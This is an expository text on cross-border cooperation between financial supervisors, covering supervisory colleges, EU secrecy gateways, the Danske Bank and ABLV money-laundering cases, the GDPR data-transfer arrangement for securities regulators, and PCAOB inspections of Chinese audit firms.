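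A college can become too big for frank discussion. One of BCCI's managers had warned of this, although he had his own reasons for wanting a small college. Supervisors of large groups therefore often have a core college for the most important members and a wider one for the rest. But a bank can be a minor part of its group and still be vital to a small host country. The Basel Committee's *Revised good practice principles for supervisory colleges* (2014), a consultation draft, therefore clarified that supervisors should balance keeping the core effective against involving host supervisors.

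Next, the members agree in writing what information they will exchange, how often and through which channels, and what they will do in an emergency. Under the Basel principles, home and host supervisors should provide enough staff and suitable systems for this, and share information continuously, not just at meetings. Like other memoranda of understanding, the agreement creates no legal gateway for sharing confidential information.

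The college then carries out a joint risk assessment, usually once a year. Each supervisor assesses the part of the group it oversees, and the consolidating supervisor combines the results in a report on the whole group. The consolidating supervisor and the supervisors of the subsidiaries have four months from receiving the report to agree on how much capital the group and each subsidiary need. If they disagree, any of them can refer the matter to the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that helps national bank supervisors work together. If nobody does, the consolidating supervisor decides for the group and each of the others decides for its own subsidiary. The host supervisor of a branch has no vote on capital, because a branch has no capital of its own.

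Between assessments, members must send each other relevant information on request, and essential information without being asked. Information is essential if it could materially affect another supervisor's view of a bank's soundness. For branches, the home supervisor must tell the host supervisors immediately if the bank runs short of liquidity or can reasonably be expected to. A rule like this would have covered FME's position in August 2008 almost exactly. But FME was telling everyone that Landsbanki was healthy, so it might not have thought it had anything to report.

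The largest banks also have crisis management groups, which plan what to do if the bank fails but may not be the first to see a failure coming. Regulation Tomorrow's *Revised principles for supervisory colleges published by the Basel Committee* (2014) notes that the revised principles distinguish these groups from colleges and give guidance on how the two should communicate.

### The secrecy duty and its main gateways

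Article 53 of the Capital Requirements Directive imposes a duty of professional secrecy on bank supervisors, but the duty does not prevent supervisors in different member states from exchanging information under the directive. Supervisors who receive this information take on the same duty. If a bank goes bankrupt or a court orders its liquidation, supervisors may also disclose confidential information in civil or commercial proceedings, unless it concerns third parties who tried to rescue the bank.

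The articles that follow set out the other main gateways:

| Article | Who may receive information | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | Authorities outside the EU | Equivalent secrecy rules, a supervisory purpose, and consent from any member state that supplied the information |
| 56 | Other financial supervisors, liquidators, auditors and, since a later amendment, money-laundering supervisors | The recipient needs the information for its own duties and must keep it secret |
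| 58 | Central banks and some other bodies responsible for financial stability | The recipient needs the information for its own tasks |
| 59 | Government departments responsible for financial legislation | National law allows it, and it is necessary for supervision or for dealing with a failing bank |

A non-EU supervisor may join a college only if all the EU supervisors in it consider its secrecy rules equivalent to their own. They check whether the foreign law protects the same kinds of information, binds staff after they leave, limits how the authority may use and share what it receives, and punishes breaches. The EBA assesses foreign authorities against these requirements and publishes its conclusions, so that each college does not have to do the whole assessment itself.

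The foreign confidentiality rules do not have to be identical, but a gap in them can keep an authority out of discussions about a bank in its own country. A parliament's power to demand any supervisory file might be such a gap. The foreign country usually has to change its law to close the gap, which the members of a college cannot do for it.

Supervisors need a gateway only for information protected by the *Baumeister* test, which covers non-public information whose disclosure would be likely to cause harm. Authorities must apply the test as of the time of the request, however they classified the information when it arrived. To protect a business secret beyond the usual five years, a firm has to show that the information is still essential to its commercial position. The case was about investment firms, but bank supervisors have a similarly worded confidentiality duty.

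Under that test, much of the information that worried DNB in August 2008 would not have been confidential. DNB had read a published International Monetary Fund report on Iceland's economy, and the price of insurance against a Landsbanki default was public. Landsbanki's current liquidity reports would have been confidential, because bad figures might have caused a run on the bank. Any doubts FME had recorded about Landsbanki would also have been confidential. DNB needed this confidential information most, and supervisors could lawfully exchange it.

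### Why a home supervisor keeps quiet

Economists argue that supervisors withhold information they may lawfully share because each puts its own country first. *Cooperation in international banking supervision*, a 2004 working paper by Holthausen and Rønde, models supervisors in different countries who oversee one multinational bank. Each supervisor has information that the others lack and cares only about its own country's welfare. They communicate by "cheap talk", meaning that messages cost nothing to send and the recipient cannot verify them.

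Holthausen and Rønde found that supervisors cannot reach the best decision about closing the bank unless their countries' interests match perfectly. The closer the interests are, the better the result. In a later version of the paper, they show that the supervisors close some banks that should stay open and leave open some that should close. The bank can also make closure less likely by choosing where it invests.

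An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. A bank has its head office in one country and a large branch in another. The home supervisor learns that the bank is in trouble and has a 20% chance of survival if nobody else finds out. If it fails, the home country loses €5 billion and the host country €10 billion.

If the home supervisor warns the host, the host will freeze the branch's assets to protect local savers, and the bank will certainly fail. The host country then loses only €3 billion, but the home country loses €6 billion because it can no longer use the frozen assets.

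| Situation | Expected home loss | Expected host loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, 20% chance of survival | €4 billion | €8 billion | €12 billion |
| No warning, 50% chance of survival | €2.5 billion | €5 billion | €7.5 billion |
| Warning, then a freeze | €6 billion | €3 billion | €9 billion |

If the bank has a 20% chance of survival, a warning would save the two countries €3 billion together but cost the home country €2 billion. A home supervisor that cares only about its own country therefore says the bank is fine. It would say the same even if failure were certain, because its country would lose €6 billion with a warning and €5 billion without one. A host supervisor that understands this learns nothing from being told the bank is fine, since it would hear the same about a bank that was certain to fail.

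A home supervisor that tells the truth can also bring down a bank that was worth trying to save. In this example, that happens when the bank's chance of survival is between 40% and 70%. The host wants to freeze the assets whenever the chance is below 70%, but a freeze is best for the two countries together only if it is below 40%. At 50%, for instance, the host would freeze the assets because waiting would cost it €5 billion on average and a freeze only €3 billion.

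An agreement to share losses could change these figures, but a new gateway would not. If the two countries agreed in advance to split the total loss in fixed proportions, both would want the decision that minimised it, and the home supervisor would no longer lose by giving a useful warning. The countries could also let a supranational authority decide. Holthausen and Rønde find that this can improve decisions even if the authority has no information of its own, presumably because it favours neither country.

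Katia D'Hulster's 2011 World Bank working paper, *Cross Border Banking Supervision*, is about the same incentive conflicts between home and host supervisors. A host may also hide problems in a local subsidiary if it fears that the parent will withdraw its support. These incentives depend largely on how important the bank is to each country. A home supervisor may give little thought to a small foreign branch, even if it holds the savings of a large part of the host country's population.

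Icelandic officials feared what the host supervisors would do. FME warned DNB on 14 August that freezing Icesave's growth could cause a run. Two days later, a central bank memorandum argued that the FSA's demands would probably cause the crisis they were meant to prevent. This fits the model, but it doesn't prove that FME gave DNB an optimistic account because of this fear, since FME may have believed what it said.

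Unlike the supervisors in the model, real ones deal with each other repeatedly, so a false reassurance can damage trust, and they can check some claims for themselves. DNB, for example, had market prices and a growing suspicion that FME was not supervising Landsbanki well. A college can make its members' claims easier to check by having them inspect a bank together or compare what the bank's managers have told each of them.

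### Whether cooperation makes banks safer

Official monitoring of colleges provides little evidence on whether they make banks safer. The Basel Committee published a progress report on its principles in July 2015, based on its own monitoring according to the Open Risk Manual. The EBA also reports regularly on EU colleges. Such reports can show whether colleges meet and complete their assessments on time, but not how the same banks would have fared without a college.

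Economists have studied cooperation between bank supervisors by comparing countries that cooperate with countries that do not. *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision*, by Beck, Silva Buston and Wagner, first seeks to explain which countries cooperate, using data on supervisory agreements among 4,278 pairs of countries from 1995 to 2013. Countries that had more to gain from cooperating were more likely to do so, did so sooner and chose closer forms of cooperation. These forms range from agreements to share information to a common supervisor, according to their summary on the economics website VoxEU.

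This pattern makes it hard to measure the effect of cooperation. If countries cooperate mainly when their banks pose serious risks to each other, a simple comparison could make cooperation look useless or even harmful. If the supervisors that sign agreements are the well-run ones, cooperation could look more effective than it is. Bank size may also matter. The Rotterdam School of Management (2019), reporting on this research, saw a "significant downside" in the findings on very large banks, which pose the greatest risk to financial stability.

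Cooperation between supervisors can also shift risk to countries it doesn't cover. Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2023) studied banking groups with subsidiaries in several countries, where cooperation agreements covered only some of the subsidiaries. They found that when cooperation covered more of a group, lending and risk increased in its subsidiaries in the countries left out. For example, a group whose supervisors cooperate in France and Spain may take more risk in Morocco.

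The cooperating countries do not bear the full cost of the risk that shifts to a third country, so they may sign agreements that would not be worthwhile if they took that country into account. Beck and colleagues estimate that this raises the likelihood of cooperation by 11 percentage points. They add in a VoxEU summary that some regulatory policies can reduce risk shifting. Wider membership of colleges might also help, but the secrecy test for non-EU authorities makes it harder to include the countries with the weakest laws.

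All these studies count agreements because researchers can find out when two supervisors signed one but can rarely see what information they shared afterwards. FME and DNB met twice in the late summer of 2008 and exchanged emails between the meetings, but DNB still did not get a frank assessment of Landsbanki.

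## Bank supervisors and money-laundering supervisors in the EU

Every bank in the EU answers to two kinds of supervisor. A bank supervisor checks that the bank has enough capital and cash and that its managers run it soundly. A money-laundering supervisor checks that the bank knows its customers, monitors their payments and reports suspicious ones to the national financial intelligence unit, which analyses the reports and passes some of them to the police. Some countries give both jobs to one authority, and others split them. Each supervisor needs to know what the other has found. A money-laundering scandal can destroy a bank, and a bank supervisor may be the first to notice that a small branch earns far too much for its size.

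When a bank has a branch in another EU country, the home supervisor is responsible for the soundness of the whole bank, including the branch, while the host country supervises the branch for money laundering. Since 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area, but it is not a money-laundering supervisor. In 2018, scandals at the Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank and at the Latvian bank ABLV led members of the European Parliament to ask how well the two kinds of supervisor were sharing information.

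### What Denmark and Estonia told each other

In early 2007 Danske bought the Finnish parent of an Estonian bank, and the next year it turned the Estonian bank into a branch. From 2007 to 2015, about 15,000 customers from outside the Baltic countries moved about 1,500 billion Danish kroner (€200 billion) through the branch. A law firm that investigated for Danske concluded that a large part of this money was suspicious, though press reports often call the whole sum suspicious. In 2013 these customers brought in 99% of the branch's profit before loan losses.

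The Danish financial supervisor, the Danish FSA (2019), published a long account of its own role. Guarascio (2019), in *Supervisors ignored Russian warnings over money laundering at Danske*, reported on a confidential and much more critical document by the European Banking Authority (EBA). The two largely agree on who warned whom:

| When | Warning or finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| June 2007 | Russia's central bank told both supervisors that clients were moving billions of roubles a month in deals "of doubtful origin" | The Danish FSA asked Danske, which saw no problem, and passed the answer to Estonia |
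| 2009 | The Estonian supervisor inspected the branch and found its controls in line with the highest international standards | It told the Danish FSA |
| January 2012 | The Estonian supervisor told the Danish FSA that the number of foreign customers worried it | The Danish FSA rejected Danske's first answer as too general, accepted a longer one and sent both to Estonia |
| Early 2013 | Russia's central bank sent Estonia a list of suspicious customers and alleged more than $3 billion in suspicious payments over two years | Estonia told the Danish FSA, and Danske referred it to the 2012 answer. Estonia reviewed the customers and found no significant breach |
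| 2014 | The Estonian supervisor inspected the branch twice and found major weaknesses | It ordered changes in 2015, and Danske had closed the department responsible by early 2016 |

The two authorities passed warnings across the border nearly every time. Each was both a bank supervisor and a money-laundering supervisor, so neither had to send the information to a separate agency in its own country. They also had a college of supervisors for Danske from 2009, and the college's annual risk assessments described money-laundering supervision at the branch from 2013.

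The supervisors did much less to check the information they received. In 2007, 2012 and 2013, the Danish FSA asked Danske's head office about the warning and forwarded the reply. The Estonian supervisor had inspected the branch and ordered improvements in the spring of 2007, before the Russian letter arrived. The EBA document concluded that neither authority had followed up the letter properly. It also found that from 2007 to 2014 they "did not cooperate with each other" effectively to address the risks, nor did they take appropriate action separately.

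The Danish FSA replies that Estonia was responsible for supervising the branch on money laundering, that Estonian inspection reports looked thorough, and that branch employees had hidden the violations from Danske's senior management in Copenhagen and from the Estonian supervisor. It also offered several times in 2013 to join an Estonian inspection, but Estonia carried out the 2014 inspections alone. The Estonian supervisor, Finantsinspektsioon (2019), counters that the Danish FSA also had the full right to inspect the branch. Danish examiners had inspected the branch's loans in 2009 and 2011.

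Neither supervisor received the most important evidence in time. In December 2013 the head of the branch's markets department warned Danske's management about possible money laundering. Managers should have realised by early 2014 that the bank's earlier answers were misleading, but they did not tell the Danish FSA until early 2015. Danish law required a bank to answer the supervisor's questions, but not to correct an answer that later proved wrong. In 2019 the Danish FSA proposed requiring banks to correct such answers.

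Confidentiality did hinder supervisors later. While investigating Danske in early 2018, the Danish FSA decided not to contact the whistleblower, partly because doing so would have revealed a confidential investigation. When it approached him after publishing its decision that May, he replied that a confidentiality clause with Danske prevented him from talking. Danske agreed to let him speak to the Danish and Estonian supervisors, and the Danish FSA told him that reporting possible crimes would not breach the clause under Danish law. He still declined, more than two years after the department had closed.

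The ECB had little to do with the case. Nouy (2018), who chaired its supervisory board, explained that Denmark was outside the ECB's system of bank supervision and that the Estonian branch was too small for the ECB to supervise.

### ABLV and the American warning

ABLV, by contrast, was under the ECB's direct supervision. With less than €4 billion in assets, it was one of the smallest banks the ECB supervised directly, according to The Asian Banker's *Latvia's problems bare European Central Bank's Achilles heel*.

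On 13 February 2018, the US Treasury's financial crime office publicly named the Latvian bank ABLV a money-laundering concern and proposed a rule that would cut it off from American banks. Agence Europe's *ECB imposes payments freeze on Latvian bank ABLV* reports that the accusations included involvement in North Korea's illegal weapons programmes. ABLV's finances deteriorated within days, and the ECB had the bank's payments frozen. On 23 February the ECB declared ABLV failing or likely to fail.

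The ECB had known for some time that ABLV had problems with money laundering. In a letter to a member of the European Parliament that May, Nouy (2018) wrote that the ECB had learned of them "on a number of occasions", that Latvia's bank supervisor had investigated and fined ABLV, and that the ECB had taken this into account in its own assessments. But the ECB could not investigate money laundering itself, so it needed the national authority to supply the facts before it could withdraw a licence for serious breaches.

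It is hard to judge whether the ECB could have done more with what it had. When the German parliament asked about ABLV, Nouy (2018) replied that banking secrecy law barred the ECB from sharing information about a particular bank in answer to parliamentary questions. The public therefore has the ECB's assurance that it followed up "to the extent possible" but cannot see the assessments that would show what it did.

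The European Commission's *Assessment of recent alleged money laundering cases involving EU credit institutions* (2019), which reviewed ten banks including ABLV and Danske, describes two cases in which foreign authorities told EU countries about planned measures against a bank only very shortly before publishing them. In both cases the bank had to close. The review does not name the two banks, but ABLV, the target of an American measure, fits the description. It adds that such measures came mainly from law enforcement bodies, which may have good reason to keep a case secret, since a bank's customers could move their money if they learned of it.

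### The missing gateway

The secrecy duty in the Capital Requirements Directive binds the ECB as well as national bank supervisors. Article 56 lists the authorities with which they may exchange confidential information, and until 2018 the list did not include money-laundering supervisors. Nouy noted in her May letter that, because of professional secrecy, exchanging information with money-laundering supervisors "requires a solid legal basis".

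The ECB's lack of a legal basis for sharing information with money-laundering supervisors mattered only where they were separate from the national bank supervisor. The regulation that set up the ECB's supervisory system already let it exchange information with the national bank supervisors in that system, including any that also supervised money laundering. In Latvia, the bank supervisor did both, and had fined ABLV over money laundering. In Malta, by contrast, the Financial Intelligence Analysis Unit supervised money laundering and another authority supervised banks.

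Information sharing from money-laundering supervisors to bank supervisors depended largely on national law. Some financial intelligence units faced stricter limits. The European Commission found that some countries' laws treated the units' analysis as criminal intelligence, which they could share only with law enforcement. Units with more freedom often did not share information systematically, and supervisors very rarely told them what happened to the information they sent.

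### What the reforms permit and require

The fifth Anti-Money Laundering Directive, adopted in May 2018, filled the gap in Article 56. It also gave the money-laundering supervisors of banks and other financial firms a common duty of professional secrecy that does not stop them from exchanging information with one another or with the ECB. National supervisors may also agree with their counterparts outside the EU to exchange confidential information. Member states had until January 2020 to change their laws.

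The directive also required the ECB and national money-laundering supervisors to agree on practical arrangements by 10 January 2019. The EBA's *ESAs announce multilateral agreement on the exchange of information* (2019) records that the EU's financial supervisory agencies approved the text that day. The agreement covers information the ECB needs to supervise banks and information the national authorities need for money-laundering supervision, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs announce multilateral agreement on exchange of information* (2019). The agreement's legal force comes from the directive, so an authority whose national law did not yet reflect the directive might not have been able to use it.

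Enria (2020), who succeeded Nouy, reported that by April 2020 the ECB had shared information under the agreement in 154 cases, with more than 20 authorities. Supervisors in 20 countries had sent the ECB findings from their inspections. Forty-nine authorities from 28 countries had signed the agreement, but none from Denmark was on the list. Enria thought late changes to national law might have kept some authorities from signing or from sending confidential information. These figures show that supervisors were using the agreement, but not whether anyone acted on the information shared.

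A revision of the Capital Requirements Directive, adopted in May 2019, required bank supervisors, money-laundering supervisors and financial intelligence units to cooperate, and removed remaining secrecy barriers between them. A bank supervisor that finds weaknesses giving it reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering must now notify the money-laundering supervisor and the EBA. Member states had until the end of 2020 to apply most of the changes. Under the later EU AI Act, authorities that check banks' AI systems have a comparable duty to inform the ECB.

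In May 2018 Nouy suggested a European anti-money-laundering authority, because a gateway could not guarantee that national authorities would send everything relevant in time. The EU created the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) in 2024. AMLA and the ECB are both based in Frankfurt but are separate bodies, and AMLA's *Memorandum of Understanding on Cooperation and Information Exchange* (2025) sets out how they work together. Huertas, a lawyer who analysed the memorandum, dates it to 27 June 2025 and says AMLA made a similar agreement with the EU's three financial supervisory agencies a few days later.

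Under the 2024 regulation, AMLA will directly supervise some of the riskiest cross-border financial firms from 2028. An EU body will then gather information on those firms without waiting for a national authority to offer it. In 2026, national authorities are still the ones inspecting banks for money laundering, and the ECB still depends largely on what they find and send.

### Whether secrecy law was to blame

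Secrecy law caused some of the trouble. Several authorities told the European Commission that confidentiality rules had prevented financial intelligence units, law enforcement and supervisors from exchanging information efficiently. The delays that Enria described also suggest that some authorities could not share information until the law changed.

But in most of the Commission's ten cases, a single authority supervised both the bank's soundness and its defences against money laundering. Many of these authorities also reacted late or mildly, which suggests that secrecy between separate authorities was not the main problem. Some authorities were critically short of staff, and one had never imposed a penalty. Bank supervisors were often unsure whether they could use their powers against money laundering, because banking law rarely mentioned it. However, the Commission chose banks with publicly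 known problems, so its cases could not include any in which secrecy had kept a scandal from coming to light.

The Danish figures suggest how much staffing may have mattered. Until July 2017 the Danish FSA had three or four people working on money laundering, for about 1,400 financial institutions. When a warning came from Estonia in 2013, they could do little more than ask the bank about it. The FSA then raised the number of staff to 15 after July 2017, and inspections rose from an average of 7.6 a year to 45 in 2018.

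Relying on the bank for information could also spread false reassurance. In November 2012 the Danish FSA wrote a letter confirming, based on what Danske had told it, that the bank had fixed faults in its money-laundering controls in Denmark. It also wrote the letter in English so that it could go to the US Federal Reserve, which was considering Danske's request to open a New York branch. In 2015 Danish inspectors found that Danske had not fixed several of the faults, so the letter that supervisors had freely shared was wrong.

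The EBA's attempt to hold the two supervisors to account failed for a different legal reason. Its investigators proposed a finding that both had broken EU law, but its board, made up of national bank supervisors, rejected it in April 2019. Only the French central bank voted in favour and twelve countries abstained, according to Vixio's *Estonia And Denmark Regulators Helped Vote Down EBA's Proposal*. The EBA's *Request to investigate a possible breach of Union law* (2019) explains that board members accepted, with hindsight, that there had been failings, but many thought the duties to supervise and cooperate were not "clear and unconditional" enough to support a finding. The members were judging their peers and might one day face the same procedure, so their reading was perhaps generous. Still, it identifies a weakness that a wider gateway would not have fixed. The law had allowed Denmark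 and Estonia to share information but did not clearly set out what they had to do with it.

A clearer duty may not be enough if a country gains from weak enforcement. In *The supervisory approach to anti-money laundering*, a study for the European Parliament, Huizinga (2018) warned that better information sharing could be ineffective while countries still had an incentive to compete for business through lax enforcement. Home and host supervisors of a failing bank face a similar conflict, but here the country with the information may profit from the activity itself. Direct supervision by AMLA would weaken countries' incentive to be lax with the firms it covers, but most banks will remain under national supervisors.

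## Data protection, state secrecy and the inspection of audit firms

The EU changed its own law so that its bank and money-laundering supervisors could share information. Securities regulators, which supervise stock markets and investment advisers, and audit regulators, which check the work of companies' auditors, often need files from countries whose laws they cannot change. A company can sell shares in New York while its offices, staff and auditor are in Shanghai. European data protection law threatened to interrupt exchanges of information that securities regulators treated as routine, and Chinese authorities kept American inspectors away from audit records for more than a decade.

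### How the GDPR put routine exchange in doubt

Securities regulators exchange files largely to investigate insider dealing and fraud. Many do so under a multilateral memorandum of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). Removing names would defeat the purpose, because the regulator usually wants to know who bought the shares and who tipped off the buyers.

The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, put this exchange in doubt wherever the European Commission had not found the recipient country's data protection adequate. IOSCO's memorandum covered cooperation between regulators and did not give the people named in the files the enforceable rights that the GDPR required. The GDPR has exceptions for specific situations, but they suit occasional transfers better than regular ones.

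The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, therefore negotiated an administrative arrangement with IOSCO for regulators on both sides to sign. BaFin's *IOSCO administrative arrangement for the transfer of personal data* (2020) describes the arrangement as "required for the lawful exchange of data" with financial supervisors outside the EU. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Notice of Administrative Arrangement for the Transfer of Personal Data* (2019) says Ontario signed so that it could "continue receiving" European information. That wording suggests the information was still arriving, so the GDPR seems to have threatened the exchange more than it stopped it.

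### The safeguards in the 2019 arrangement

The arrangement needed the approval of data protection authorities. Their joint EU body, the European Data Protection Board, examined the draft's safeguards in early 2019 in its *Opinion 4/2019 on the draft Administrative Arrangement* (2019).

A regulator may send data only if its own or the recipient's official duties require it, and the recipient may not use the data for an incompatible purpose. The data must be accurate and limited to what is necessary. The recipient must keep them secure, delete them when it no longer needs them, and report any breach to the regulator that sent them.

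People can ask whether a regulator has sent their data abroad, see the data and have errors corrected. The law may restrict these rights to protect an investigation, so that a regulator need not tell a suspected insider dealer that it has sent their file abroad. Each regulator must also publish a general notice. The Alberta Securities Commission's *EU Administrative Arrangement Notice* (2021), for example, states that the commission may pass personal data to other financial regulators, law enforcement and self-regulatory bodies.

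The negotiators had to reconcile this kind of onward transfer with the GDPR. The conditions depend on where the new recipient is and why it wants the data:

| New recipient | Conditions for passing data on |
|---|---|
| In another country, outside the arrangement and without an EU finding of adequate protection | Written consent from the regulator that supplied the data, and assurances from the recipient that match the arrangement |
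| In the same country, as a general rule | The same consent and assurances |
| In the same country, but exceptionally unable to give assurances | Important reasons of public interest, which the supplying regulator's member state must recognise |
| In the same country, for a purpose consistent with the original one and necessary for either body's duties | No consent or assurances |
| In the same country, under a legal demand or duty | No consent, but the supplying regulator must hear about it first, and the recipient must try to limit what it hands over |

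These conditions are looser than the originator consent rule in EU banking law. If Ontario's regulator receives a French file on a fraud, it usually doesn't need to ask France before giving the file to a local prosecutor pursuing the same fraud. Securities regulators could do little with foreign evidence if they needed new permission for every court case.

The arrangement is not legally binding, which made redress harder to provide. A person whose data a regulator misuses can go to a court or another competent body, but only as the applicable law allows. The regulators must try to settle the dispute, if necessary through non-binding mediation. If the supplying regulator still believes that the recipient has broken the terms, it must suspend transfers until they resolve the matter. An assessment group reviews signatories' conduct and can recommend removing one.

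The European Data Protection Board approved the draft on 12 February 2019, less than six weeks after receiving it. It found the safeguards appropriate but attached conditions because the arrangement is not binding. National data protection authorities must authorise its use, monitor it, and stop the transfers if the safeguards no longer work. Regulators must record complaints and cases in which a foreign authority passed data on in response to a legal demand. The EDPS (2019), the data protection supervisor for EU institutions, separately authorised ESMA to use the arrangement.

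Suspension is probably the strongest protection in the arrangement, because a regulator that misuses a file risks losing access to future ones. But it does little for people whose data have already leaked, and it stops the exchange of information that the arrangement was meant to preserve.

### Inspections that go directly to a firm

The arrangement covers personal data that one public authority sends to another, but American inspectors often want records directly from firms. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examines investment advisers registered with it, including foreign ones, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

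When the SEC asks a private adviser in Paris for its clients' emails, the adviser cannot rely on an arrangement between public authorities and has to find another basis in the GDPR for sending them. If it finds none, it may break European law by answering or American law by refusing. Sending the records through the French regulator could avoid this conflict, but the SEC would then depend on that regulator for an inspection it normally carries out itself.

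The PCAOB handles a similar problem with audit firms largely through agreements with individual countries' audit regulators, and signed one with Cyprus as recently as December 2025. European law does not seem to have kept PCAOB inspectors out permanently. In December 2021 the PCAOB's acting chair, Duane DesParte, contrasted China with the "robust international regulatory cooperation we experience everywhere else in the world". In April 2024 the PCAOB fined KPMG Netherlands a record $25 million, according to its *All International Updates*.

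### What Chinese law prohibited

Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the audit failures at Enron and WorldCom, and gave it authority over foreign auditors of US-listed companies. Its inspectors choose audits and read the work papers, which record what the auditor checked and found. In China, several laws blocked their access to these papers.

*Expert Report of Donald Clarke* (Clarke, 2013) analysed the relevant Chinese laws for the SEC's enforcement division, which was pursuing five Chinese audit firms for withholding work papers. State secrets law made unauthorised disclosure a crime, and its broad definition of secrets included other matters "as determined by state authorities". A company that gave a secret to its auditor was supposed to mark it, but an unmarked document could still be secret. Clarke knew of no case in which authorities had found a state secret in an audit firm's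 work papers.

A firm that was unsure could ask the State Secrets Bureau. KPMG's Chinese affiliate said it had asked and that the bureau had refused to consider a request from a private firm. Clarke thought the refusal violated Chinese law, but he found the firm's account plausible.

Regulation 29, issued in 2009, also treated work papers as archives, which nobody could take out of mainland China, even to Hong Kong, without permission. The firms had apparently not thought of their papers as archives. PwC's affiliate normally kept paper files for ten years, and its policy did not mention asking the archives authority before destroying them.

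Under Regulation 29, an audit firm had to report a proposed visit by foreign inspectors to the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) in advance. If the inspectors requested papers without coming to China, the firm needed approval from the secrecy or archives authorities when the papers fell under their rules, but Clarke found no written requirement to ask the CSRC. The PCAOB, which wanted to inspect firms in person, therefore faced a clearer written obstacle than the SEC, which was asking for documents.

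The firms said that the CSRC had told them orally not to hand anything over. According to EY's affiliate, an official said that this applied to work papers "whether those work papers are prohibited by law or not". The firms' expert, Xin Tang, argued that the CSRC's authority over audit firms and foreign cooperation already required them to seek its approval. Clarke, the SEC's paid expert, agreed that the CSRC could impose such a duty but found no rule that did so. He expressed no view on whether the oral orders had been given. But a firm that needs the CSRC's permission to work can hardly ignore an oral order from it.

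The SEC's administrative judge ruled that the firms had acted wilfully, according to Mondaq's *Big 4 Ban Raises Challenging Conflict of Law Issues*. The article also quotes the SEC's complaint that the CSRC had been "unable and/or unwilling" to provide tangible help.

China later made approval a statutory requirement. Since March 2020, Article 177 of its Securities Law has barred anyone from giving documents about securities business to foreign parties without the consent of the CSRC and other competent departments. It also bars foreign securities regulators from gathering evidence directly in China. Since September 2021, Article 36 of the Data Security Law has required official approval before anyone gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement body. Under both laws, Chinese authorities decide case by case whether to approve a transfer.

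### From the 2013 memorandum to the threat of delisting

In May 2013 the PCAOB signed a memorandum with the CSRC and China's Ministry of Finance on sharing audit documents for use in investigations, but it did not allow inspections. According to Subject to Inquiry's *The PCAOB and Chinese Regulators Reach Enforcement Cooperation Agreement* (2013), each side needed the other's written consent before passing non-public information to another regulator, but the PCAOB only had to notify the Chinese authorities before passing it to the SEC. Mondaq's *Implementation of the MOU Entered into Between US PCAOB and Chinese Regulators* explains that the CSRC could also refuse to provide papers it considered sensitive.

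The PCAOB (2013) welcomed the memorandum as an important step, but later added a note to its announcement saying that Chinese cooperation had "not been sufficient" to obtain documents and testimony in time. Audit firms used the memorandum as a reason not to cooperate. According to a PCAOB release on Webb-site, PKF's Hong Kong firm refused to testify about its audits of a Chinese company, arguing in part that the PCAOB had to go through the Chinese authorities. The PCAOB revoked the firm's registration in January 2016. Conventus Law (2017) reports that the PCAOB took action in 2017 against another Hong Kong firm, Crowe Horwath, which said the Ministry of Finance had told it to withhold documents.

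Punishing audit firms put little pressure on the officials who gave the orders. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020 targeted listed companies instead. If the PCAOB found for three consecutive years that a foreign authority was preventing complete inspections, the SEC had to ban trading in the shares of companies that had used the affected auditors throughout those years. Chinese companies would therefore lose access to American investors if China kept its secrecy rules.

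On 16 December 2021, the PCAOB (2021) announced that it could not completely inspect or investigate audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. In the 13 months to September 2021, 15 of these firms had signed the audits of 191 public companies, together worth about $1.9 trillion. Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms* reports that the SEC then named more than 170 companies that used such firms, while press reports put the number facing delisting at about 200. The totals differ partly because the PCAOB counted signed audits and the SEC went through companies' annual reports.

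### The eight audits of 2022

On 26 August 2022, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) signed an agreement with the China Securities Regulatory Commission and China's Ministry of Finance. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) lists three requirements. The PCAOB would choose which firms and audits to inspect and which possible violations to investigate, without consulting the Chinese authorities. Its staff would see complete work papers and could keep the information they needed. They could also interview and take testimony from anyone involved in the audits.

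More than 30 PCAOB staff tested the agreement in Hong Kong over nine weeks that autumn. They inspected KPMG Huazhen, from the mainland, and PwC in Hong Kong. They deliberately chose the kinds of audits that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. They began with five audits and added three after seeing more information from the firms. Adding audits also let them test whether the Chinese authorities would accept choices they had not prepared for. The PCAOB reported that it received every document it requested, without redactions, and that the CSRC arranged for the witnesses to appear.

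On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its 2021 finding. SEC chair Gary Gensler said that this restarted the three-year period, and that the decision was about access, not audit quality. Later that month, Congress shortened the period to two years.

The PCAOB published the results in May 2023. Caixin Global's *US Audit Watchdog Finds Deficiencies in First China Inspection* (2023) reports significant shortcomings in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four by PwC. The PCAOB called the rate unacceptable, though it had said earlier that the number and type of problems were consistent with first inspections elsewhere. It had chosen audits partly for their risk, so the rate can't be generalized to all Chinese audits. Still, investors who relied on the seven deficient audits had not been getting the checks they paid for.

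### Inspections since 2023

The next round covered about a dozen companies, including Didi and NetEase, according to the Taipei Times (2023). In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reports that the PCAOB barred a Hong Kong firm in July 2025 over its audits of the coffee chain Luckin and two other companies.

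By September 2025 the PCAOB was in its fourth year of inspections in China and Hong Kong. In the PCAOB speech *Financial Statement Auditors*, acting chair George Botic said that inspectors had reported critical findings at every firm they had inspected there. He added that about 70 mainland companies had gone public in the United States that year, most of them with auditors based outside China. The PCAOB can inspect a New York auditor without China's permission, but most of the evidence about a Chinese client is in China, and the auditor may rely on someone there to check it. In December 2025 the PCAOB punished an American firm partly for failing to supervise an unregistered Chinese one.

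No finding against China was in effect that month, according to the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*. American officials were still suspicious. In February 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators that new PCAOB members would examine whether China was gaming the agreement (Roland 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*).

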